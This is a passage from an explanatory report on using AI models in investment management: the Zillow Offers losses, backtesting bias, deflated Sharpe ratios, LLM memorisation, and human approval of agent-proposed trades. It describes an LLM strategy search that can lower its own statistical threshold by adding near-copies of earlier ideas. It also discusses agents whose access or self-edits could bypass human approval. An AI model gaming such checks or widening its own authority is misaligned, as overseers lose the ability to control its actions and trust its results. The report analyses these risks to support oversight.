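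*VCBench* (2025) is a better basis for comparing language models. It is a standard set of records for predicting whether young start-ups will succeed, and it hides identities, which limits look-ahead bias from the models' training text.

### Zillow Offers

Zillow, which runs the most visited property website in the United States, bought, repaired and resold homes from 2018 to 2021 through a business called Zillow Offers. It was trading for itself, not investing for clients as an asset manager does, but the case shows in unusual detail how a pricing model can lead to purchases that staff are unable to correct.

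Much of the inside account comes from former employees quoted in the *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022), which the investor Jeremy Jaeger filed on behalf of Zillow shareholders. No trial has tested these allegations. Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* reports that a judge has scheduled the trial for September 2027.

Zillow's process for buying a home usually began with the Zestimate, its computer estimate of the home's current value. Pricing experts adjusted the estimate, and other models forecast how long the home would take to sell and how its value would change in the meantime. Zillow then made an initial offer, inspected the home and subtracted the cost of repairs. In February 2021 it began using the Zestimate itself as the initial offer for some homes, which removed the pricing expert from that step, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District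 of Washington's *Order* (2022).

Zillow aimed to earn money from fees and to keep the gain or loss on each home within 2%. According to a commentary in GeekWire, the Zestimate's reported average accuracy was roughly 96% nationally, which implies a typical error about twice the target margin. For homes already on the market, accuracy was close to 99%, probably because the asking price helps predict the sale price.

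In February 2021 Zillow's chief analytics officer said that when owners rejected an offer and sold elsewhere, the sale price differed from Zillow's offer by less than 1%. But rejected offers are a poor test of accuracy because of adverse selection. Owners are more likely to accept an offer that is too high, so Zillow's errors could have been much larger on the homes it bought than on the ones it didn't.

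In early 2021 house prices were rising quickly and Zillow's offers were too low. The company made 5.49% per home before interest in the first quarter, well above its target range, but bought only 1,856 homes and fell behind its rival Opendoor. Managers responded with a plan to buy faster, named Project Ketchup as a pun on "catch up". The complaint quotes a Wall Street Journal report, *What Went Wrong With Zillow?* (Parker and Putzier, 2021), which found that the company had coded automatic add-ons into its system. One add-on could raise an offer by as much as 7%, and the system routinely overrode the analysts whose job was to confirm prices.

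The most specific account of what staff could change comes from a former analyst, who said he could edit other values in the pricing spreadsheet but not the amount added by the "Offer Calibration System". The add-ons were about $10,000 at first, and the largest he remembered was $100,000. After he priced one home at $800,000, the system added $75,000. By his account, the add-ons applied to about 10% of offers at first and 90% by September 2021.

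The analyst told his manager that the add-ons were distorting prices, and colleagues complained in the company's chat system. The machine-learning team insisted that the amounts were correct. When the analyst reviewed homes that had not sold after 60 or 90 days, he concluded each time that they would have sold at his own price. Zillow rated him partly on the accuracy of his valuations, so he had a reason to blame the add-ons, but other former employees also described deliberate overpayment.

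Accounts differ on whether the model or its managers caused the error. Fortune (2022) reported that the algorithm struggled in an overheated market and that Zillow overpaid because it believed its own inflated numbers. A second former employee said that Zillow left the algorithm alone and put the add-ons on top of the algorithm's prices to win market share. Zillow's lawyers argued in court that these add-ons were no different from adjustments to its pricing models.

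The timing fits the second employee's account better, since Zillow's offers in early 2021 were too low to buy enough homes. The first analyst, however, believed that the add-ons reflected the machine-learning team's forecast of prices 60 to 90 days ahead. If so, a poor forecast and a push for volume may both have contributed. The analyst could not reduce the final price in either case.

**How the losses grew.** Zillow's purchases rose to 3,805 homes in the second quarter and 9,680 in the third. Michigan Public (2021) reported that it sold only 3,032 in the third quarter. Zillow had also cut its repair budgets and the rates it paid contractors to make its offers more attractive, and many contractors stopped taking its work. Unrepaired homes piled up, and the complaint cites a press report that each one cost about $225 a day to hold, or roughly $20,000 over three months.

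In October 2021 Zillow paused new home purchases and blamed a backlog of repairs. It still completed 8,594 purchases in the fourth quarter under contracts it had already signed. On 2 November it announced that it would close Zillow Offers and cut a quarter of its staff. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said that home prices were far harder to forecast than the company had expected.

Zillow Group (2021) wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million in the third quarter and expected another $240 million to $265 million of losses in the fourth. Inman (2021) reported that the home-buying division lost $422 million in the third quarter. According to a court's summary of the complaint, reprinted in Zillow Group's *Appendix* (2026) to a Supreme Court petition, the company admitted overpaying for nearly 18,000 homes and put the write-down at up to $569 million, or about $32,000 per home.

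An asset manager that buys property for clients must follow a mandate and usually needs a committee vote for each building. Zillow's offers had neither limit, but an asset manager would face the same delay before errors become visible. In the third quarter of 2021 Zillow bought more than three homes for every one it sold, so its resale results covered only a small part of what it was buying. A fund that holds buildings for ten years would have even fewer sales to learn from. Its analysts would also need authority over the final bid, because checking the model's estimate gives little protection if someone can raise the price afterwards.

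## How a model is tested before its ideas are used

Zillow learned how far off its offers were only when it resold the homes. An asset manager who picks listed shares can test a model on decades of past prices and find many of its errors before investing any money. The tests usually begin with a backtest, which simulates how a strategy would have done on past data, and end with a trial using a small amount of real money.

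### Using only what investors knew

A backtest has look-ahead bias if it uses information that was not available at the time of the simulated decision. Late accounts and changes in index membership are familiar sources of this bias, but news can cause it too. Many backtests match headlines to prices by calendar date. Companies often report earnings just after the market closes, so these backtests trade on that news at a closing price set before it came out.

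*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) measured the effect with a simple rule that bought a US share for a day after good earnings news and sold it short after bad news. With headlines matched by date, the rule earned 32 basis points (0.32%) a trade. When Wang used publication times and traded at the next opening price, it lost 6.7 basis points a trade. The difference came mainly from 178 headlines that appeared after the market closed.

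Choosing companies that are successful today can inflate test results even more. Wang used 56 of today's large US companies, and an equal investment in each would have gained 40.1% in 2020, against 17.2% for a fund tracking the S&P 500. Mismatched prices are harder to spot. *Recommender Systems in Financial Trading* warns that a backtest can seem to show foresight if the prices used to size positions come from a different time than those used to make the recommendations.

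Developers can check for leaks by replacing all prices and headlines after a chosen day with random values and rerunning the simulation. If any input up to that day changes, later data has leaked into it. Wang planted four kinds of leak to test this check. In the 2026 data, it missed three of them because none of the chosen days was a day when the agent made decisions. After Wang moved the check to decision days, it caught all 48 planted leaks.

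### Separate periods and walk-forward testing

A model can fit its training data closely by learning chance patterns that won't recur, so Gu, Kelly and Xiu used separate periods for training the model, choosing its settings and testing it. If the model predicts next month's return, developers also need to leave a one-month gap between periods, or the last training outcomes will fall inside the next period.

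Walk-forward testing repeatedly trains a model on past data and tests it on the period that follows. For example, the developers train the model on data up to the end of 2015 and record its picks for 2016, then add 2016 to the training data and record its picks for 2017, and so on. The test follows the same retraining schedule that the firm will use. It can reveal that all the profit came from two good years. But it covers only one history, so it can't show how the model would perform in conditions that never occurred during that time.

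Test data also becomes less useful each time it is reused. A developer who sees a poor result, changes an input and runs the test again is using the test data to choose settings. After twenty rounds, the "final test" is part of the training, even though its dates have not changed. Fixing the main test in advance, as Sarkar did, avoids this.

### Trading costs and capacity

A realistic backtest deducts commissions, the gap between buying and selling prices, and the fund's own effect on the price. Wang estimated that last cost as

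impact = σ × √(order size ÷ daily trading volume)

where σ is the share's daily volatility. For a share with 2% daily volatility, an order for 1% of the day's volume costs an extra 0.2%, and an order for 4% costs an extra 0.4%. Quadrupling the order doubles the cost per share, so the total cost is eight times as high.

Capacity is the amount of money a strategy can invest before these costs use up its profit. In the earlier example, a pick from the top tenth of a useful model's list beat the average share by 0.88 percentage points a month. Suppose the fund buys the share in one day and sells it in one day a month later. By Wang's formula, impact alone uses up the 0.88 points once each order reaches 4.8% of a day's volume. For a share with €20 million of daily trading, that is just under €1 million. A fund with 100 such positions would therefore reach capacity at about €100 million. It could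 trade more slowly, but would then act on some of the picks late.

Strategies whose rankings change quickly are especially vulnerable to trading costs. Wang had GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, score the tone of each day's headlines, and the scores correlated slightly with the next day's returns. However, 82% of the top-ranked shares changed every day, and a cost of 2.7 basis points on each purchase and sale would have eliminated the profit. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a reproduction of one trading system in which costs reduced the Sharpe ratio from 0.43 to 0.22.

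Simulated costs are assumptions, so rerunning the backtest with costs doubled is worthwhile. Rerunning it on other software is also useful, since *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) warns that the same strategy can have materially different Sharpe ratios in different backtesting programs.

### Paper trading and a small live allocation

In paper trading, the model makes recommendations on current data and the firm records them without acting on them. These recommendations form a shadow portfolio, which shows what the manager would have earned by following them all. Look-ahead bias can't arise as long as the firm saves each recommendation before the market moves, because nobody knows the outcomes yet. Paper trading also exposes practical faults, such as data that arrives after the model needs it.

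A simulation can't show the price the fund would really have paid. To find out, the firm lets the model invest a small amount of real money, perhaps 1% of the fund. Staff also learn which orders fail and which shares they can't borrow to sell short. But small orders barely move prices, so success with €1 million does not show that the strategy would work with €100 million.

Both tests are usually too short to prove skill. A yearly Sharpe ratio measured over T years has a standard error of about 1/√T when the true ratio is near zero. After one year the error is 1.0, so a strategy with a true ratio of zero has a 31% chance of showing 0.5 or better. A true ratio of 0.5 would be two standard errors above zero only after 16 years. Wang's runs of about a year each had similar uncertainty, with a median 95% interval for the Sharpe ratio that was 3.9 wide.

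### Selection among many trials

Backtests cover more years, but they let a firm try many strategies and keep the best. Over five years of data, a worthless strategy's estimated Sharpe ratio has a standard error of 1/√5, or about 0.45. If a firm tests only one such strategy, a ratio above 0.9 is unlikely. If it tests N of them, the ratio it should expect from the best is

SR₀ = standard error × K(N)

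where K(N) is the average value of the largest of N independent draws from a standard normal distribution. For 1,000 strategies K is 3.24, so the best is expected to show a ratio of about 1.45 although none of them has any value. That is higher than the 1.35 that Gu, Kelly and Xiu's neural-network portfolio earned before costs over 30 years.

| Worthless strategies tested | Expected best ratio, 5 years of data | Expected best ratio, 20 years of data |
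|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 1.12 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 1.45 | 0.72 |
| 10,000 | 1.72 | 0.86 |

Most of the inflation comes from the first hundred trials, and four times as much data halves it.

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, built a test that corrects for the number of trials and for returns that don't follow a normal distribution. It approximates K(N) by

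(1 − γ)Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γΦ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))

where γ is about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. The deflated Sharpe ratio is then

DSR = Φ[(SR − SR₀)√(T − 1) / √(1 − g₃SR + (g₄ − 1)SR²/4)]

Here SR is the strategy's Sharpe ratio per period (usually a day), SR₀ is in the same units, and T is the number of periods. The skewness g₃ is negative when large losses are more common than large gains, and the kurtosis g₄ is high when extreme returns are frequent. A strategy that earns small steady profits and occasionally crashes therefore gets a lower DSR.

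Suppose the best of 1,000 strategies has a yearly Sharpe ratio of 2.0 over five years. Taken alone, that is 4.5 standard errors above zero, but it is only 1.2 above 1.45, which gives a DSR of 0.89 if returns are normally distributed. The strategy would need a ratio of about 2.2 to reach 0.95, a common threshold.

A deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR) of 0.89 means that a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1.45 would show a ratio below 2.0 in 89% of five-year samples. It does not mean that the strategy has an 89% chance of working. The standard is strict, because the best of 1,000 independent worthless strategies would exceed even 1.74 only 5% of the time. A low DSR is therefore a reason to collect more data before investing, not proof that the strategy is worthless.

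A short test period can't support many trials. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) had 139 test days and logged 545 trials, which gave a daily SR₀ of 0.26, or about 4.1 annualized. None of its strategies came close to that threshold. *Alpha-R1* (2025), which describes a language model that screens trading signals, attributes its DSR values below 0.95 to having only one year of test data.

The number of trials depends on how researchers choose the result. Xu and colleagues give the example of four prompts combined with three memory settings, which makes 12 configurations. If researchers run each configuration five times and choose the one with the best average, they have chosen among 12 options, but if they keep the single best run, they have chosen among 60. FinMem, a trading agent that Xu and colleagues reviewed, used the risk setting that had earned the most in the test period.

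*The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, by Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, describes a method that uses the returns of every candidate strategy, including the discarded ones. For example, a firm can split the history into ten blocks, find the best strategy on five of them, and check whether it falls below the median on the other five. The firm repeats this for all 252 ways of choosing the five blocks, and the share in which the winner falls below the median estimates the probability of overfitting. A winner that stays above the median can still lose money if most of the candidates do.

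### Systems that generate hundreds of ideas in an hour

Agents such as Man Group's AlphaGPT make trials fast and cheap. In *Can a search hold its own bar?*, Gençay (2026) ran 53 searches in which a language model, GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 5, proposed trading strategies, backtested them and revised them. A full search of about 100 candidates took 28 to 80 minutes and cost roughly $2 to $7. Ten searches run in parallel would produce about 1,000 candidates in about an hour for less than $70.

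In 16 searches, the system always reported the strategy it had selected on raw backtest results. On US shares, these strategies had a median Sharpe ratio of −0.22 on later data when GPT-4.1 ran the search and 0.38 when Claude did. In the other 37 searches, a strategy also had to beat a threshold, SR₀, which the program recalculated after every trial. In 36 of them, no strategy passed. The one strategy that passed had a Sharpe ratio of 0.58 on later data (95% interval −0.29 to 1.54). None of the 53 selected strategies had a ratio reliably different from zero.

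The correction stopped the system from presenting lucky results as discoveries. The test did not show whether it would also reject good strategies, because Gençay did not plant a truly profitable one among the candidates. The later data could confirm only large effects, because the intervals typically extended about 0.9 on either side of the estimate.

About 100 candidates amounted to only 6 to 8 independent return streams, because the models mostly proposed variations on the same ideas. Counting every candidate as a separate trial raised SR₀ by 0.19 to 0.36 compared with counting only independent trials, so it was the more cautious choice.

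An agent can also lower SR₀ by adding mediocre near-copies of earlier ideas. Gençay's program estimated the standard error from the spread of the trials' Sharpe ratios, and near-copies narrow that spread faster than they raise K(N). Adding thirty near-copies lowered SR₀ by a median of 0.18. Gençay's most reliable remedy was to never let SR₀ fall during a search.

Few researchers make such a correction. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) reports no known earlier work on trading strategies from language models in which researchers adjusted their results for the number of strategies tried in their own search.

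### Look-ahead bias in language models

A backtest can have look-ahead bias even when its inputs are correctly dated, if the language model's training text already covers the outcome. On 28 July 2020 Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make drug ingredients, and the next day its shares rose by as much as 318%. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* gave Llama-3.3-70B, a Meta model, only the company's name, its ticker and the date, and asked whether the shares had gone up or down. The model gave "up" a probability of about 99.99%. A correct forecast from the Kodak headline in a backtest therefore wouldn't show that the model can analyse news.

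The study repeated the question for 91,357 headlines from 2012 to 2023. For about 23% of them, the model put at least 95% of the probability on "up" or "down" rather than "unknown". Its forecasts from the headlines were more accurate when it was less likely to answer "unknown". A one-standard-deviation rise in the probability of a definite answer strengthened the link between forecast and next-day return by about a third. In 2024, after the end of the training data, the model almost always answered "unknown" and the extra accuracy disappeared.

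That is stronger evidence than a simple fall in performance after the cutoff, the date when a model's training data ends. *Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested five trading agents built on GPT-4o in half-year periods before and after its cutoff. Their Sharpe ratios fell by 51% to 62%, although the market rose by about 13% to 14% in both periods. But a Sharpe ratio measured over half a year has a standard error of about 1.4. The five agents also traded the same market in the same months, so their results are not independent.

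Memorised outcomes don't always improve a backtest. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. Its answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real moves, compared with a statistically insignificant 0.25 for periods after its training cutoff. But adding real names to the data did not improve the model's forecasts. Across several models, agents that saw real names and dates mostly just kept more of their money in shares. The size of the bias varies with the model and the task, so a firm has to measure it for the prompt it uses.

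### Remedies and their limits

The easiest remedy is to tell the model not to use its memory, but *From Knowing to Doing* (2026), which presents a benchmark for trading agents, cites evidence that this fails. The benchmark instead disguises the data. Similarly, Wang replaced company names with codes and dates with day numbers, and rescaled all prices to start at 100. The model can still recognize a company from distinctive events, such as a camera maker receiving a government loan to produce drug ingredients. Disguising the data also keeps the model from using legitimate knowledge, such as what the company sells.

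Testing only on data from after the cutoff avoids the problem, if the vendor has stated the date correctly. But each new model starts with almost no such data. A firm that adopts a model six months after its cutoff has half a year of data to test on, which is far too little to judge a strategy.

To avoid look-ahead bias, some researchers train language models only on text from before a chosen date. In tests for *DatedGPT* (2026), versions with look-ahead bias had higher Sharpe ratios than clean versions of the same models (3.65 against 3.20 for one, and 1.46 against 0.86 for another). Training models on date-limited text is expensive, and a clean result applies only to the model tested, not to a larger commercial model that the firm may use for live recommendations.

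### What a reviewer should ask to see

Published research often omits information a reviewer needs. Xu and colleagues checked 18 studies of language models in trading against six criteria. None of the studies fully documented when its information became available, what the model might have memorised, how it chose its securities, what trading cost, or how it selected its final configuration. Of the ten studies that used real market prices and gave complete dates, eight had no continuous test lasting at least a year. The researchers picked the studies by hand, so these counts don't describe the whole field, but they show which questions a development team may not have answered.

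A portfolio manager or committee can ask for four things before the firm's formal independent validation. The first is the number of trials, with a log that includes abandoned ideas, repeated runs and the rule for choosing the winner. If the team didn't keep a log, nobody can calculate a deflated Sharpe ratio, and a good backtest justifies only paper trading.

The reviewer also needs to know the training and test periods, the day each type of information became available, and the day the list of securities was drawn up. For a language model, the team should name the exact version and its training cutoff.

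Test results should show returns before and after trading costs, along with the assumed cost per trade and the amount invested. A result that turns negative when costs double is too fragile for a strategy that trades often.

Finally, the reviewer should see every recommendation since the team froze the model, including those the manager rejected. Scheduled retraining can continue if the team fixed the procedure in advance, but the record must restart if the team changes the prompt, an input or the language model. One year is too short to prove skill, but it can cast doubt on a backtest. If a model's Sharpe ratio was 2 in the backtest and zero in the first year after the freeze, the first-year result is about two standard errors below the backtest.

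## The path from a recommendation to an order

Even a well-tested model only produces a list of proposed investments, and several people and programs can block each one before the fund buys it. *Recommender Systems in Financial Trading* describes their work through a fictional portfolio manager. The example below follows a similar workflow, with an invented fund, company and set of limits.

The fund holds €500 million, almost all of it in European shares. Its mandate allows at most 5% of the fund in one company and 25% in one industry. It also caps tracking error at 4%, measured as the yearly volatility of the gap between the fund's return and its index's. The company, Tarn Pumps, makes industrial pumps. Its shares cost €40 each, and investors trade about €30 million of them a day.

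### Arrival on the list and the analyst's check

On Monday morning Tarn is ninth on the model's list of 1,200 shares. If the model has an information coefficient of 0.05 and a share's monthly return typically differs from the average by 10%, Tarn should beat the average share by about 1.2 percentage points over the next month. Its chance of beating the average is just under 55%.

The list also has to include Tarn's ticker and a proposed amount, because other programs will use them. Many firms use up to 15 software packages a day, according to the chapter, so one error can spread to many programs. If the list shows another company's ticker, every later check may be accurate but about the wrong share. Fixed rules can remove some companies, such as those that have received a takeover bid, and the portfolio manager can skip any name. If software forwards the top names automatically, nobody reads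 the list as a whole, which might have revealed, for example, that seven of the top ten companies sell to the same customers.

An analyst then reviews Tarn. He sees its score, the model's past record and the inputs that contributed most to the score, mainly a low valuation. Tarn's market value is €2.4 billion and its last yearly profit was €150 million, so the shares cost 16 times earnings, against 21 for similar companies. The analyst opens the annual report and finds that €10 million of the profit came from selling a factory, which won't happen again. Without it the ratio is about 17, which is still low. If €60 million of the profit had come from the sale, the ratio would have been nearly 27, and he would have dropped the idea.

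A program that checks Tarn against the model's own data feed would miss the factory sale, but an AI agent that reads the report could find it. Some firms already use agents as analysts. *Agentic Co-Investing* (Chen, 2026) describes one at the asset manager Purpose Investments, where Chen manages portfolios. The agent gathers data on six Canadian banks and suggests when to depart from a fixed trading rule. Chen writes that this work used to take an afternoon, and that the portfolio manager still decides how confident to be in a trade and how large to make it.

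A firm may use the time saved to cover more companies rather than to check each one more carefully. In Bloomberg's *Fleet of AI Bots Will Supercharge Hedge Fund Power, Nettimi Says* (2026), the hedge fund founder Divya Nettimi imagines that an analyst who once covered 20 stocks could cover 200 with a fleet of agents. In a 40-hour week, the analyst would have 12 minutes for each company instead of two hours, which isn't enough time to read Tarn's annual report.

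### The "what if" risk run

The risk team now adds Tarn to a copy of the portfolio to see how the risk would change. They try a purchase of €10 million, or 2% of the fund. Ignoring what the fund sells to pay for the shares, the new tracking error is

T′ = √(T² + 2ρTwσ + w²σ²)

where T is the current tracking error (3.6%), w is the size of the position (2%) and σ is the volatility of Tarn's return relative to the index (28%). The correlation ρ measures how closely that relative return has moved with the fund's own. If ρ is 0.3, tracking error rises to 3.8%. If ρ is 0.8, because the fund already owns many similar companies, it rises to 4.06% and breaches the limit. The model's ranking can't show this, because it doesn't depend on what the fund owns.

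The risk team can reject the idea or ask for a smaller position. Software does the arithmetic better than people, but a fully automatic check would pass the trade because 3.8% is below the 4% limit. A risk officer can also ask whether the correlation ρ is still right, since a value measured in calm years may be much too low for a crisis.

### Limits and position size

Several limits determine how many shares the fund can buy.

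| Limit | Rule in this example | Largest purchase |
|---|---|---|
| One company | 5% of the fund | €25 million |
| Loss on one position | 0.5% of the fund if the share falls 25% | €10 million |
| Ease of sale | Five days of selling at 5% of daily trading | €7.5 million |
| One industry | 25% of the fund, which already holds 23.8% | €6 million |

The smallest figure applies, so the fund can buy at most €6 million, or 150,000 shares. Compliance staff can stop a larger order, and their software can block it automatically. Automating this check has little downside, because a computer applies a 25% cap more reliably than a person does.

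Choosing a size within the limits takes more judgement. If Tarn's daily volatility is 2% and the fund buys 5% of each day's volume, Wang's formula gives a market impact of about 0.45%. Buying and later selling €6 million of shares would cost about €54,000. The expected gain over the average share in the first month is €72,000, which leaves €18,000 after costs. A share ranked 100th, with an expected lead of only 0.7 points, would lose money at the same position size and trading cost. An automatic rule that sizes positions by conviction score and ignores costs might buy both.

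Risks can also build up gradually without any single trade breaching a limit. CFA Institute's *When AI Trades, Who Is Responsible?* (2026), an opinion post, describes a portfolio that becomes too concentrated in this way. In the invented fund, ten holdings of 1.2% in ten industries might all depend on data-centre construction, which would expose 12% of the fund to one trend. The post warns that firms widen limits to reduce overrides and never tighten them again. It recommends that investment committees regularly review how often an automated system operates close to its limits.

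### Approval, execution and the record

The portfolio manager receives the analyst's note, the risk figures and the proposed size. She can reject the idea, shrink it or wait. Unlike the earlier reviewers, she compares Tarn with everything else the fund could do with €6 million, including not investing it. If software approves every trade that passes the limits, nobody makes that comparison. Her screen may give an incomplete picture. *Recommender Systems in Financial Trading* notes that such software shows the data users ask for, which may not be the data that mattered most to the recommendation. She decides to buy because she expects to keep Tarn for longer than a month, which spreads the trading costs over a longer period. Her approval covers 150,000 shares at no more than €41 each and expires on Friday.

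The trader starts on Tuesday and plans to buy 37,500 shares a day for four days. On Wednesday Tarn warns that its profit will fall, and the shares drop to €35. The €41 cap doesn't stop the purchase, because the price is now below it. A trader who sees the news can pause the order and call the manager. An execution algorithm would keep buying unless somebody had also set it to stop below a certain price.

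A person who only executes trades gives limited protection. Fortune (2024) reported on an exchange-traded fund in which AI chose the investments and human staff executed the trades to avoid "hallucinations or errors". Someone in that role might notice an order for ten times too many shares, but would not judge whether the shares were worth owning.

At Purpose, a single command-line interface lets users view holdings, prepare orders and send them to the market. Chen writes that an agent can work at any of these stages. In such a system, an agent's access rights determine whether it can only recommend trades or also place them, so changing those rights could remove the human step.

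After the trade, the firm needs a record of the recommendation, the model version, each check, the approval and the prices paid. Software can capture all of this automatically, but the manager has to write down her own reasons, and she should do so before she knows how the trade turned out. The record should also include the ideas she rejected, which the firm needs for its shadow portfolio. The firm may find grounds in the record to stop a later purchase.

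Records matter even more when language models help make the recommendation. Ang, Azimbayev and Kim (2026), in *The Self-Driving Portfolio*, point out that the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs, and that vendors change and retire models. They recommend archiving the exact prompts, outputs and model identifiers behind each decision, because the firm may never be able to reproduce the outputs.

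### From choosing ideas to approving a portfolio

In the Tarn example, people check the idea at several points. Some funds described in 2026 reports still have a person make the decision but automate most of the work before it.

Magnetar Capital, an $18 billion investment manager, was preparing a fund in which hundreds of AI agents would find ideas, analyse companies and make recommendations. Portfolio managers would still make the investment decisions and execute the trades. Magnetar's staff would mainly oversee and improve the agents instead of researching companies. These details come from Hedgeweek's *Magnetar to launch AI powered hedge fund with bots replacing analyst teams*, which relays a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources. In such a fund, the portfolio manager could be the first person to look closely at an idea. If the agents overlooked Tarn's factory sale, she would have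 to find it herself. Hedgeweek's *AI powered hedge fund startups seek edge over industry giants* describes a similar division of work at several new hedge funds with small teams.

At Poesis, a ten-person firm in California, agents also propose the trades and help time them. *Goldman Sachs and Capital Group Veterans Will Open Poesis's AI-Run Equity Strategy* (2026) reports that founder Alex Popa and the investment team set the risk limits and approve every trade before execution, although its headline calls the strategy "AI-run". The strategy has traded the founders' own money since August 2026 and should open to outside investors in early 2027.

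Poesis can realistically review every trade because it trades little. It holds 80 to 100 stocks for about three years each. With 90 stocks, that means about 30 purchases and 30 sales a year, not counting changes in position size or trades that hedge against a market fall. A 90-stock portfolio with the 82% daily turnover of Wang's headline strategy would need about 148 approvals a day, or about one every three minutes.

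In a one-week experiment, Poesis also let teams of agents run two strategies entirely on their own, without approvals. Both strategies stayed within their mandates, according to The Insider's *Бывшие управляющие Capital Group и Goldman Sachs запускают хедж-фонд*, a Russian-language summary of a Bloomberg report. A week is very short, and an agent can stay within every limit and still choose poor investments.

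Ang and colleagues automate far more. Their system decides how much of an institution's money to put into each of 18 asset classes, such as US large companies, gold or government bonds, but doesn't pick individual shares. People write the investment policy statement, which sets the goals and limits much as a mandate does, and 44 agents do the rest. Some forecast the return of each asset class, and 21 others each build a complete portfolio by a different method. Those 21 review and vote on one another's work, and a "CIO agent" (short for chief investment officer) combines the portfolios into one and writes a memo to the board.

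In a trial run in March 2026, tracking error had a strict limit of 6%, and the final portfolio's was 2.4%. Other limits were targets that the agents could miss if they explained why. The target for volatility was 8% to 12%, but the agents recommended a portfolio with 7.5%. In a simulation of 1996 to 2026, its largest drawdown was 25.6%, slightly beyond the 25% target. The memo is meant to flag such deviations for the investment committee. Ang and colleagues present the run as an illustration of the process, not as evidence of good returns.

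The board can question the memo, but its main decision is whether to approve or reject a finished portfolio. If it meets every quarter, it makes that decision four times a year. Objecting to a single assumption is harder than striking Tarn off a list. For example, one agent cut the expected return on US growth shares from 8.2% to 6.2%. A trustee who disagrees can't just reverse that cut, because many of the portfolio's weights depend on it. The agents would have to run again, and the new portfolio might differ for unrelated reasons, since their answers vary between runs.

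The agents' votes don't fully replace human review either. The method that won the vote received 3.1% of the weight in the final mix, while the one ranked 19th received the most, 11.1%. Ang and colleagues say this was intentional, because the vote screens the methods and the CIO agent then favours portfolios close to the average of all 21. They are more worried that agents built on the same language model may share its mistakes, so that 21 methods that look different are really making the same bet. They suggest using several language models and keeping some conventional calculations that don't use one.

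In its 2026 press release *Lumenai to Launch First Fully Agentic AI Hedge Fund*, Lumenai Investments describes AI agents as the planned fund's decision-makers, with people overseeing governance, risk and strategy.

### What happens if nobody answers

The design choice that matters most for oversight is whether a trade needs active approval or goes ahead unless someone objects. Both designs can show the portfolio manager the same proposal and the same two buttons. But when the manager is ill, on a flight or too busy to read a proposed purchase, the fund still buys if trades go ahead by default, whereas the proposal expires if active approval is required.

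Suppose the manager receives 100 proposals like Tarn over a year and reads 60. Under active approval, the fund doesn't act on the other 40. Based on the earlier calculation, those would have earned an average of €18,000 each in their first month after market impact, or €720,000 altogether. If proposals instead go ahead unless the manager objects, the fund keeps those gains but also acts on any proposal with a serious error that a reader would have caught. Assume that each such error costs 10% of the position, or €600,000. One error among the 40 would leave the fund about €100,000 better off than under active approval, while two would leave it about €500,000 worse off.

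That calculation assumes the model works. If it has stopped working, each purchase from an unread proposal loses about €54,000 in market impact on average, and the purchases continue until somebody notices. Active approval is therefore the safer default for new investments, especially when the model's advantage is small and unproven. The firm misses more gains under active approval if the manager often falls behind, but it can reduce that loss by limiting the number of proposals the model makes.

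The case for active approval is weaker for trades that reduce risk. If a fund breaches a limit overnight, waiting until morning for a manager's approval may be riskier than selling a small amount automatically. A firm could require approval for every purchase and let software make certain sales up to a fixed size. It would need to set that size carefully, because automatic selling in a falling market can push prices down further.

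In Ang and colleagues' design, one agent compares past forecasts with results and can then rewrite the system's code and instructions. A person must approve changes above a "materiality threshold", but smaller ones take effect automatically. The agent can't edit the investment policy statement or the files that enforce it, and the system logs every change. But many small changes could add up to a large one that nobody approved, so the firm should also limit the combined effect of changes made between reviews.

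A button that approves 50 trades at once satisfies a rule that requires active approval, but it gives little more protection than treating silence as approval. People also miss errors in proposals they do read. Ang and colleagues suggest that the investment committee record its response to each deviation flagged in the memo. A portfolio manager could similarly write a sentence about each trade before the system releases the order.

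## Whether portfolio managers improve on the model

A manager's written reasons show why she approved or rejected a trade, but not whether her decisions help the fund. To find out, the firm has to compare her portfolio with the one she would have had by following every recommendation. Comparing the fund with an index isn't enough. If the model's picks beat the index by 3 percentage points a year and the fund beats it by 2, the fund looks successful even though her overrides cost the clients a point a year.

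Following every recommendation in a ranked list of 1,200 shares requires a fixed rule for turning the list into a portfolio, such as buying the top 50 in equal amounts and updating the holdings every month. A manager can depart from that rule by vetoing a share the rule includes, adding one it excludes, or changing the size of a position, and she may be good at one of these and bad at another. None of the studies below compares the same fund with and without overrides, so the evidence comes from forecasting contests, laboratory experiments and fund returns.

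### Stock analysts against an AI analyst

Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, built an "AI analyst" and compared its 12-month forecasts with those of brokerage analysts. (Sean Cao is not the Cao who worked on EQT's venture model.) Their January 2022 draft covers about 948,000 target prices that 11,341 analysts set for 6,190 companies. The AI analyst combined several methods that predate today's language models, including decision trees and an LSTM, a neural network for sequential data. It used accounts, economic data and the text of company disclosures, but not the analysts' own forecasts.

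In the published results for 2001 to 2018, the AI analyst was more accurate than the human in 54.5% of cases, according to Maryland Smith's *Why Man + Machine Adds Up to Better Stock Picks* (2024). Even after the researchers corrected the analysts' forecasts for predictable biases, the humans were more accurate in only 46.5% of cases.

The researchers then gave the model the analysts' forecasts as an extra input. The combined model beat the AI alone in 54.8% of cases, according to the research site Alpha Architect. It also avoided about 90% of the analysts' extreme errors and 40% of the AI's. In the draft, an error is extreme if it is larger than 90% of analysts' errors on the same company over the previous three years.

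In this combination, however, the analysts had no veto. They supplied a number, and the model set its weight. The result therefore supports using a manager's views as an input to the model, but it doesn't support letting her overrule the model.

A simulated portfolio in the draft is a closer test of overrides. It bought shares on which the AI was more optimistic than the median analyst and sold short those on which it was less optimistic. After adjustment for five common risk factors, it earned between 0.75% and 1.14% a month. When the model and brokers' analysts disagreed, siding with the model was therefore profitable on average, but these analysts don't manage the money and may have reasons to be optimistic.

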